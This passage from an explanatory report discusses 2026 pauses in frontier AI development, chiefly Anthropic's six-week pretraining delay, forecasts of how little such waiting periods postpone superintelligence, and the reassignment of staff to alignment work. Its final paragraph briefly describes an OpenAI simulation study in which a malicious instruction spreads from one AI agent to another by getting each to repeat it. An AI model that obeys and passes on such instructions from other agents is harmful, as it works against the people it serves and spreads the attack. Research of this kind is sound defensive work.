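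Some readers doubted that the delay was a real pause because Anthropic's other research and development continued. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether the company had simply finished pretraining some models and would now spend the time on later stages of their training, as it might have done anyway. Another replied that Anthropic was also making sacrifices, such as moving researchers to safety work.

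Lifland's group estimated that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though it thought this was a slight underestimate. The effect is small because the rest of the company's research continues during the delay. The group expected more from Anthropic's experiment of waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research, which would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic kept it up. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the same group's model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. A 60-day wait, the low end of what Amodei wants the law to require, would delay it by 126 days, well short of the extra year or two he hopes for.

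The number of people studying existing models is a better measure of what a pause could teach researchers than the length of the delay to dangerous capabilities. Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees from the teams that advance its models to alignment and related work, according to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. In six weeks, 100 people do about 12 person-years of work, which is within the rough range for all of the Circuits team's work on InceptionV1. But many of them will be new to the subject, and only some are likely to study how existing models work. A hundred people also can't finish in six weeks a two-year series of experiments that must be done one after another.

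Neither company appears to have credited any of these pauses with a new finding about how an existing model works. The closest candidate is a study that OpenAI published on September 25, during its second halt. It showed in simulations that a malicious instruction can spread from one AI agent to another by getting each agent to repeat it. The work almost certainly began before the halt, because OpenAI published it only five days after the incident. Anthropic's delay will last until at least January, so it is too early to know what its reassigned staff will find.
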